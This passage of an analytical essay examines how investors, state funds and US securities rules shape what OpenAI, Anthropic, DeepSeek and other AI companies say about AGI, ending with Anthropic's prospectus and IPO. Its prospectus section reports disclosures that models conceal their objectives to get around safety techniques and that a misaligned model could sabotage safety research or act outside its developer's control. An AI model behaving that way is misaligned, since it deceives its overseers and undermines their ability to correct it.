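The change suited what he was selling, but he also had a point about the term. He can fairly claim to have been consistent, since the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" already implied that the term's meaning changes.

OpenAI (2025) set out its new agreement with Microsoft that October. An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI before it took effect. A declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI itself, and OpenAI agreed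 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The amendment that ended the AGI clause also ended Microsoft's exclusivity (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total.

Amazon's deal of February 2026 may have reversed the incentive. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at the end of March and $35 billion later. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, had reported that the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire later found in the official filings that either a share listing or a certain milestone would oblige Amazon to pay the remaining $35 billion, but the companies had blacked out the milestone's definition. If the milestone was AGI, declaring it would bring OpenAI $35 billion, whereas under the old Microsoft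 clause it would have cut Microsoft off.

Altman's remark to CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", is weak evidence that the milestone was something other than AGI, though GeekWire takes it as a sign of that. A deal could pay out when AGI is reached without ending then. Brockman's statement in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger is better evidence.

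### Gulf funds

Because sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states, they want some things that venture funds don't. The Gulf monarchies hope AI will help replace oil as a source of income and influence, so American executives have offered them computing capacity in their own countries as well as shares. In February 2024, Huang told a summit in Dubai that every country needed to produce its own intelligence, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

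In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, OpenAI wanted them to invest in its wider computing network. The first agreement, announced that month, was with the Emirati company G42 for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI offers states infrastructure in this pitch, and presents AGI mostly as a reason not to be left out.

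The main Gulf investor in American AI developers is MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Semafor reports that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. MGX was also among the firms that led OpenAI's $122 billion round with SoftBank. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's fund backs, has invested in xAI. By holding several competitors, these funds have bet on the whole industry, so their purchases are unlikely to be a reward for what any one executive said.

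Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism seemed "too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived. In July 2025, *Wired* obtained a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message's central passages. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He acknowledged that the decision would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", but concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

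According to *The Intercept*, he also conceded that investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache". *Wired* reports that he distinguished a purely financial stake from building large data centres in the region, which he still opposed because it would put the technology itself in the hands of authoritarian states. OpenAI had agreed to build large data centres there two months earlier.

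Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, and MGX joined both 2026 rounds. Their stakes are probably small. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reports that in February MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would have bought less than 0.3% of the company at a $380 billion valuation.

The message is unusually good evidence of Amodei's motives because he wrote it for employees, not for investors or the public. His opinion of authoritarian states had not changed, but he set it aside for money because he thought Anthropic could do more good at the frontier than behind it. That argument could justify almost any investor who helps a company stay at the frontier.

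Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, went further, telling The Intercept that the Emirati stake suggests Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI is "a cynical policy position". In May 2026 the company published a policy paper urging America and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, without mentioning that one such government owned shares in Anthropic. It is fair to criticise that omission, but cynicism is harder to establish, because a cynic would have had little reason to tell his own staff about the drawbacks.

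### Do investors pay for warnings?

Anthropic's early history is the best evidence that warnings about AI sometimes attract investors. In 2022, when it had no revenue, the company raised $580 million with a ten-slide deck that Dominguez (2026) calls a "safety-first pitch". The lead investor was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was already funding projects meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, and Anthropic's warnings appealed to him because he shared its fears. This kind of selection can favour sincere founders. Few later investors were like him, and by 2023 the company was writing to investors about automating the economy.

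Some investors who don't share the fear see a commercial use for it. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports the argument that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. One investor said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings where a company pitches its shares to investors before listing. But another, Paul Kedrosky, told Axios that investors were "all over the map", and that some worried the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. In the arithmetic above, a warning can raise the probability that investors assign to AGI while lowering the share of the profits they expect to keep.

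Other investors openly dislike the warnings. Gavin Baker argued in August 2026 that Amodei had helped cause a public backlash against AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. Amodei denied responsibility for the public's gloom, though Ma (2026) reports that he accepted there was a trust problem. In NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*, Bill Gurley, an early backer of Uber, speculates that Anthropic's leaders believe they are creating a superior species, and fellow investor Jason Calacanis accuses the company of "delusions of grandeur".

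An investor may back a company even after criticizing how its chief executive talks about AI. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 Nvidia's Huang accused Amodei of describing AI as so powerful and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Anthropic was also going to need a lot of chips, and five months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

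Warnings about jobs are a special case, because the AGI profits in the arithmetic come from replacing paid labour, a prospect that attracts investors but alarms everyone else. In May 2026 Amodei, who had predicted a "white-collar bloodbath", appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at a press briefing on financial services. Fortune (2026) reports that he offered a milder theory there. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the other 10%, which grows until it fills their time and makes them ten times as productive. He then qualified this.

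Altman admitted around then that he and his colleagues had been "pretty wrong" about the effect on office work. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) points out that both men softened shortly before their companies' expected share listings, as public hostility to AI grew. They may also have softened because the mass layoffs hadn't come.

Investors have been fairly relaxed about Anthropic's precautions, perhaps because they expected them to be brief or conditional. The company raised its $65 billion seven weeks after withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but by then it was promising to make a model of that class widely available within weeks. It made its conditional proposal for an industry-wide pause only after the round had closed. Anthropic is more tightly bound by its legal status as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to weigh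 the long-term benefit of humanity against its shareholders' interests. Axios suggested in June 2026 that this could lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

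## Chinese venture and state investors, and whether state money explains restraint

Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, cites figures from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, showing that China's AI companies have together raised $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. That is well below the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion, and Anthropic raised about six times as much in a single $65 billion round in May 2026. Government-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. If these investors dislike talk of AGI, they now make enough deals to affect what founders say.

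### Who funds Chinese AI companies

Alibaba and Tencent play roughly the same role in China as Microsoft and Amazon do in America. They develop their own models, sell computing power and buy shares in younger developers, including Zhipu. Manufacturers invest too, and the battery maker CATL is one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.

Private venture firms have become a less important source of money for Chinese AI companies. American firms used to be major backers, but since January 2025 the US government has barred American investors from funding Chinese AI and chip companies. In April 2026, according to Lazarus, China's top economic planning body told the AI developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American money without its permission. The order followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, which had alarmed Beijing. An article in The Diplomat (2025)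 describes a "dramatic downturn" in private venture capital, which Beijing wants state money to offset.

Much of that state money passes through government guidance funds. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia) describes these as funds that central and local governments set up with private venture capital to invest in sectors the state has chosen. The first date from 2005, and by the end of 2021 China had more than 1,800.

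The central government also invests directly. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the government has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures (a yuan is worth about 15 US cents). The most prominent fund is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the "national AI fund").

### What state investors answer for

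A city government usually invests because it wants companies, jobs and tax revenue inside the city. Jin Yuhang runs a venture firm in Sichuan whose investors used to be mostly private. In Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025), he said he began to feel like "the Minister of Investment Promotion" as government funds multiplied. An adviser quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* says that officials at government funds once cared only about meeting targets for land use.

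These officials also have to account for public money they lose. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* lists risk aversion, bureaucratic constraints and incompetent management among the reasons most such funds fall short of their ambitions.

This could favour applications over AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official at a city fund has 10 million yuan to invest. An AGI laboratory has a 10% chance of returning fifty times the money, and a company that makes inspection software for local factories has a 90% chance of returning one and a half times the money. Otherwise each returns nothing. The laboratory would return 50 million yuan on average and the software company 13.5 million, so a venture fund would choose the laboratory. But the official gets no share of the profits and may have to explain any loss to auditors, which makes the software company the obvious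 choice. A founder who wants the city's money therefore has good reason to talk about factory applications rather than AGI.

The official's preference depends on how superiors judge results. If they assessed 20 such laboratories together, one success would more than make up for the other 19 failures, and the chance that all 20 would fail is only about 12%.

In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 25 measures on guidance funds. Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) describes them as an attempt to correct how the funds invest and lengthen their horizons. *Beijing's new VC blueprint*, an asiabits newsletter article, reports that new state venture funds will have ten years to invest and ten more to collect their returns, and that single losses won't count against them. KrASIA's adviser says fund officials now ask about "product-market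 fit", meaning whether customers want what a company makes. That question is more commercial than one about land use, but a laboratory with no product would find it no easier to answer.

CSET and PitchBook support parts of the argument that state money explains restraint. CSET documents the state funds' caution, and Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the state invests in the sectors it can most readily address, such as chips, computing infrastructure and hardware. But CSET is assessing how well the funds work as industrial policy and Gao is describing where the money goes, so the claim that cautious funds make founders talk less about AGI needs separate evidence.

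### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek is a useful case because it had no outside investors until 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* reports that Liang had presented this as a way to protect the company from pressure over its products. By 2026, training models had become too expensive even for a profitable hedge fund to finance.

Investors were eager to fund DeepSeek. In April, the company was reportedly seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. When the round closed in June, it had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion.

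They were also accepting an unusual pitch. Bloomberg reported in May, while the round was still open, that Liang had told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models instead of chasing short-term revenue. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites someone with knowledge of an online meeting that month. According to this person, Liang returned to AGI repeatedly and said DeepSeek was interested only in what would make its models more intelligent.

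Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan of the round. His investment is better evidence that he believes in DeepSeek's plans than anything he told investors, because he would lose a fortune if the plans failed. It also kept him in charge. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes, and they can't sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. Only the national AI fund could buy shares directly in DeepSeek and get voting rights.

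Early accounts of the state's part in the round were unreliable. Lazarus wrote in May that the government's semiconductor fund was the lead investor, but Jiang reported after the round closed that this was wrong and that Liang had contributed the most. Accounts also differed on how much the national AI fund put in. The best-supported figure is 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the round, which The Information reported, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan financing revealed"), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

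Company registration records support it. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the national AI fund owned about 0.28% of DeepSeek in July, and the outside investors' partnership owned about 8.52%. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for roughly a third of the partnership, so the whole partnership must have raised about 30 billion. If the national AI fund paid the same price per share, its stake cost about 0.99 billion yuan (30 × 0.28 ÷ 8.52).

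The fund's right to vote gives it little power, because a shareholder with 0.28% can't outvote a founder who controls nearly all the rest. Its influence would have to come from its connection to the central government, and Beijing would have that influence over DeepSeek without owning any shares.

### The leaked transcript

On the night of July 22, a purported transcript of the May meeting began to circulate on the Chinese internet. It is dated May 20 and runs to about 34,000 characters. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting") published the text with a warning that names and figures may be wrong, because software transcribed the speech and AI tidied it up without separating the speakers.

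There are reasons to take the leaked transcript seriously. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"), report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for its contents. Its main message also matches what Bloomberg and Jiang had published before the leak. A forger could have read those articles, so the match is better evidence for the message than for the exact words. The reports that Liang said AGI comes before revenue do not depend on the transcript.

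The word in it that caught on in China was "restraint" (克制). Liang meant forgoing money now to improve the odds of reaching AGI later, not keeping quiet about AGI. DeepSeek sets its prices so that the hardware pays for itself in ten months, although he thought doubling prices would nearly double revenue. When its user numbers surged in early 2025, the company didn't try to build a giant consumer app around them. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come.

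He was more specific about AGI than many American executives are with investors. He expected progress in steps. The industry had learned to make models reason at length and was now turning them into agents that carry out tasks. The next problem was continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after training. Such a model might develop its own successor, and robots would come after that. He saw consumer and business products as by-products of this progress.

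The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated the question-and-answer session. One investor pointed out that DeepSeek would eventually have public shareholders, and asked how Liang would balance pure AGI research against the capital markets. "We want it all," he replied. He said a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses that year would give the company a commercial base, and with more the next year it might be close to a profit. He thought selling access to its existing models could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped altogether. Liang was offering investors a chance of AGI on top of an ordinary business, much as in the American pitches, but he advised them unusually firmly not to expect the ordinary business to come first.

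Liang was also asked whether DeepSeek had a model to follow, such as Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He answered that Bell Labs hadn't needed to make money and DeepSeek did, because "the government won't give me a single cent". Within weeks the national AI fund had agreed to give him a billion yuan in return for shares. That doesn't contradict his remark, since the money was not a gift and he was explaining why a company has to support itself. Still, it is an odd thing for a founder to say if his main concern is to please the state.

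Other remarks were more politically awkward. Liang reportedly described a dependence on Nvidia's chips and a persistent gap with America. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the document, puts the gap at 12 to 18 months and DeepSeek's computing power at a twentieth of its American rivals'. Even if DeepSeek spent the whole 50 billion yuan, he said, it couldn't train a model as large as the largest American ones.

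### The second round

DeepSeek was by then raising money again. On July 25, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors it was suspending the deal, days before they expected to sign. People familiar with the matter attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration at the online reports about his comments.

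Liang's AGI ambitions were already public before the suspension, so their disclosure probably doesn't explain it. He had stated them in interviews for years, and Bloomberg had reported the AGI pitch in May without any known consequence. The remarks about Nvidia and China's lag were newer, and more embarrassing for a government that wants technological self-reliance. Liang may also have objected to the leak of a private meeting. None of the people who spoke to Bloomberg said which of these was the reason.

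The round resumed and closed in October. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that put the total at $15 billion, nearly twice the initial target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts it slightly higher, and 东方财富网's more detailed summary gives it as 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek reportedly enlarged the round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it feared an AI bubble might burst.

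State investors were far more important this time:

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
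| State investors' share of the money | 2% | about 27% |

The increase came from large state-owned companies, not from the national AI fund. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. These companies run their own businesses, and the telecom operators in particular may want DeepSeek's models for their customers.

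Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the second round's investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, based on November's registration records. If state investors supplied 27% of that round's money, they own a little under 5% of the company, or about 5% with the national AI fund's earlier purchase. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which is true but could suggest a much larger stake.

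### Comparing companies by ownership

If state shareholders discourage talk of AGI, companies with more of them should talk about it less. A company should also talk about it less after they invest than it did before.

Zhipu has the most conspicuous state investors of the well-known Chinese start-ups. In *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, Chang and Li list a Beijing city AI fund, a development company from the city's Zhongguancun technology district and two state-backed investors from Hangzhou, which joined in March 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and several private venture firms also hold shares. Moonshot and MiniMax have relied more on technology companies and private investors.

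| Company | State investors | What its leader has said about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Several, from at least two cities | Tang says the company researches superintelligence and how to control it |
| Moonshot | Fewer, though accounts differ | Yang calls AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years |
| MiniMax | Fewer | Yan compares the pursuit of AGI with the Long March |
| DeepSeek before June 2026 | None | Liang calls AGI the company's destination |
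| DeepSeek since October 2026 | About 5% | No known change of goal |

The prediction fails for Zhipu, which has the most visible state backing but is among the least restrained companies in discussing both AGI and its risks. On January 10, 2026, shortly after its shares began trading in Hong Kong, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang and Yang both gave keynotes, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang has also been more willing than most Chinese executives to discuss the dangers, including those of self-improving AI.

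Zhipu's founders and their allies controlled about 37% of the votes before the listing, so its state investors may have wanted Tang to be quieter but been unable to make him. But they chose to invest, and Tang's ambitions were well known by the time the Hangzhou investors arrived. If state funds were selecting founders who talk only about factories and hospitals, Tang was a large exception.

Moonshot is harder to classify. Lazarus lists its $700 million round of January 2026 among financings she attributes to government entities and state-backed corporations, but she does not say which of them invested in Moonshot. Whatever the size of the state's stake, Moonshot does not support the claim that state money explains restraint. If the stake is larger than people generally assume, Yang is another founder who talks openly about AGI with state money behind him. If it is small, Moonshot and Zhipu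 say much the same thing despite having different owners.

DeepSeek's own history is limited evidence. 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* ("150 billion yuan in half a year: capital chases the 'technological idealist' Liang Wenfeng"), observes that DeepSeek's official account has still posted only about models, open-source releases and technical reports since news of the fundraising broke in April. That shows no change, but DeepSeek already said so little in public that it could hardly become much quieter. The statements about AGI that 孔 quotes in October all date from the May meeting or earlier. The state's holding became substantial only a few weeks ago, and a change in Liang's tone could take longer to appear.

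Research institutes offer another test of whether state money explains restraint, because some of them get most of their money from the state. Hannas, Chang and Chou find in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are openly pursuing alternative routes to AGI, in which AI learns by acting in real environments. Institutes with research grants face different demands from companies with shareholders, but if officials objected to the term "AGI", they could most easily remove it at the institutes they fund.

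State investors may not object to the term "AGI", because its Chinese equivalent, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Beijing's city measures on 通用人工智能 promise the same support for computing, data and applications as documents about ordinary AI. According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". A city government that wants more productive factories has little reason to object to AGI in that sense.

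The evidence counts against the idea that state money makes founders hide an interest in AGI. The founders of all four companies have declared that interest, including the two that have taken state money most visibly. State investors could still have a weaker effect, on which applications executives promote or how often they mention danger. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody has published the full count of state holdings needed for a proper comparison.

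### Other reasons for restraint

Chinese executives still sound more cautious than American ones, especially about when AGI will arrive. A shortage of chips is one plausible reason. Liang told investors that only a lack of computing power prevented DeepSeek from building larger models, and that the company was nowhere near the point where making them larger would stop helping. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, also names hardware as one of China's main obstacles in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

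A company that is a year or more behind gains little by announcing that AGI is close, because listeners will expect an American rival to get there first. This explains why a company would be cautious about dates better than it explains why it would not mention the goal. When an investor asked Liang for a timeline for continual learning, he described the problem and gave no date, but he was willing to say that he was pursuing AGI.

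Private investors can be cautious too. The person who asked Liang how he would reconcile AGI with the capital markets was taking part in a funding round with only 2% state money. Yao says that Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for AI, and that China has too few people ready to bet on entirely new approaches. Under those conditions, any investor, state or private, might prefer to hear about customers than about AGI.

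This explanation worked better before 2026. By October, investors were offering DeepSeek, which openly put AGI ahead of revenue, enough money to double the size of its round. They may have been attracted more by its reputation than by its theory of AGI, but the theory evidently didn't put them off.

Liang's reticence is also partly a matter of temperament. He avoided publicity and refused outside money for years before any state fund owned a share of DeepSeek. Feng writes that his modest manner appealed to a Chinese public that values humility and long-term ambition. But temperament can't explain a national pattern, given that Tang and Yang are giving keynotes at a conference with AGI in its name.

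The remaining explanation is that officials influence companies as policymakers, not as shareholders. Xi Jinping and other leaders have urged companies to concentrate on applications that raise efficiency and can be sold quickly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in WMAL (2025). Such advice reaches every company, whoever owns it, so it would produce similar behaviour at Zhipu and Moonshot, whereas shareholder pressure should produce a difference. The two companies' leaders say similar things, which fits influence through policy better than influence through ownership.

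Policy doesn't seem to require silence about AGI either. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Party wants applications for their commercial value and political legitimacy, and frontier research because breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreign technology and could lead to AGI. CSET likewise says China has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI while spreading AI through its economy. An executive who talks about applications in public and AGI at a research conference may be following both parts of this policy.

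Officials can also influence companies more directly than by buying shares. The planning body that told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without its permission was acting as a regulator, so it didn't need voting shares in any of them.

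## Stock markets and the rules for selling shares

DeepSeek's investors could question Liang for nearly four hours before investing. People who buy shares on a stock exchange rarely meet the chief executive, and most know less about the business than a venture fund would. Governments therefore regulate what companies tell them, mainly through the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Under these rules, some statements about AGI carry much more legal risk than they would in an interview, while others carry almost none.

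### What American law punishes

In the United States, a company registers its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contains an untrue statement about an important matter, or leaves out something they needed to know to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares have that defense, but only if they investigated properly. Buyers who win can recover the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares are now worth.

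The same law bars a company from offering its shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and for some time afterwards its written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that excites investors can count as one even if nobody mentions shares. After *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

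Anthropic's announcements show this effect. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced in a few sentences that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing. It cited Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it says little else. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company using this confidential procedure must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow. Anthropic published its filing on October 26 and began its roadshow 15 days later, on November 10. That day it announced the number of shares and the price range, and reminded readers that it would make the offer only through a prospectus.

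During an offering, companies can still publish the factual information they regularly give customers, and can privately gauge large professional investors' interest. Executives can therefore announce a product fairly safely, but predicting the company's future is risky.

Predictions are especially risky legally in an initial public offering (IPO). The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that are already public from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, provided they attached meaningful warnings, but it excludes IPOs. An executive who tells a conference that AGI is two years away usually risks only embarrassment, but the same prediction in an IPO prospectus could become evidence in a lawsuit.

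Companies can reduce this danger by writing "we believe". In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead if the company withholds facts that undermine it. Courts also tend to forgive forecasts that come with specific warnings, which gives companies another reason to include many warnings.

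### Why companies list every danger

The SEC requires a prospectus to describe the main risks of buying the shares, known as risk factors. Shareholders may sue if a company omits a danger that later materialises, but they have no loss to sue over if it lists one that never does. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

Suppose a company is selling $80 billion of shares (the numbers here are invented). A serious AI accident would halve their value, and if the prospectus hadn't mentioned this danger, the buyers could recover their $40 billion loss from the company. Mentioning it makes investors pay 0.1% less, which costs the company $80 million. The company should mention the danger if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $40 billion is $80 million. A company whose leaders put the chance at 0.5% will therefore include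 the warning, and so will one whose leaders put it at 20%. In Spence's terms, the warning doesn't separate the two companies, so investors learn very little from it about what either one believes.

It is equally weak evidence of marketing. The lawyers would want the warning in the prospectus even if it put buyers off.

Years of public warnings had made it close to compulsory for Anthropic to list human extinction as a risk factor in its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had ignored the subject, shareholders could have accused the company of hiding from them a danger it had described publicly. Extinction itself would leave no shareholders to sue, so the legal threat to the company comes from smaller accidents and from its own past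 statements. Semafor had already asked in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk factor.

Risk factors are more informative when they report something that has already happened, because a company has to admit such a problem if it knows of one and gains nothing by inventing one. A federal appeals court let shareholders' claims against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 proceed partly because the companies had warned that problems might occur when they already had.

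### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's October 26 filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risk disclosures. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company going public. The passage that attracted the most attention warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The full sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is less direct than the headlines. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. The sentence includes no probability and no statement of whether Anthropic shares the concerns, so it could be true even if the company thought they were absurd.

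Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Mowshowitz and Nolan reach different conclusions partly because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with what he already knows of Anthropic. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging strategy because it covers what the same speaker tells different audiences. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, for example, is much blunter than the sentence his company gave investors.

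The filing is more specific about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work, put vulnerabilities into the training of later models, or act outside Anthropic's control. It also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. Its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

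These passages are better evidence of genuine concern than the sentence about extinction. Anthropic is reporting observations of its own models, and a company that had observed nothing similar couldn't honestly copy the wording. The admissions might also worry customers. But Anthropic could have faced lawsuits for leaving the information out, so the passages don't prove that it would have volunteered it, and they also confirm that its models are powerful.

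Anthropic also tells investors that a catastrophic AI accident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company might then have to pay for the damage itself, which is a fairly ordinary kind of financial risk to warn shareholders about, though the scale is unusual.

Mowshowitz writes that the core business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors are therefore reading that, to win, the company must hand more of its research to AI, which could weaken its control over the AI.

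Public shareholders who dislike Amodei's warnings can sell their shares, but on most questions they can't outvote him and his co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on those questions. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will generally choose most of the directors.

### The roadshow and the sale

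The prospectus opens much more optimistically, saying in its first paragraph that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Anthropic uses the same passage to introduce its founders' letter on its website for the offering. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic uses the words "We believe" to introduce its prediction that abundant AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did.

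The roadshow video on the same website is more commercial still. Three of its eleven chapters feature customers, and others cover products, computing, strategy for business customers and the financial model. Safety shares one chapter with frontier research. Anthropic presents the insurer AIG as one of three satisfied customers in the video, but doubts in the prospectus that insurers could cover a catastrophe. Below the video, Anthropic reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, more than 12 times that of a year earlier.

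The contrast suggests that Anthropic didn't think fear of extinction was the best way to sell its shares. It had a strong legal reason to discuss the danger in the prospectus, but it had more freedom to choose the video's subjects, and it gave most of the chapters to the business.

Investors were eager to buy. Anthropic had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that it settled on $83 on November 18, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its valuation in the May funding round. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares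 for members of the public.

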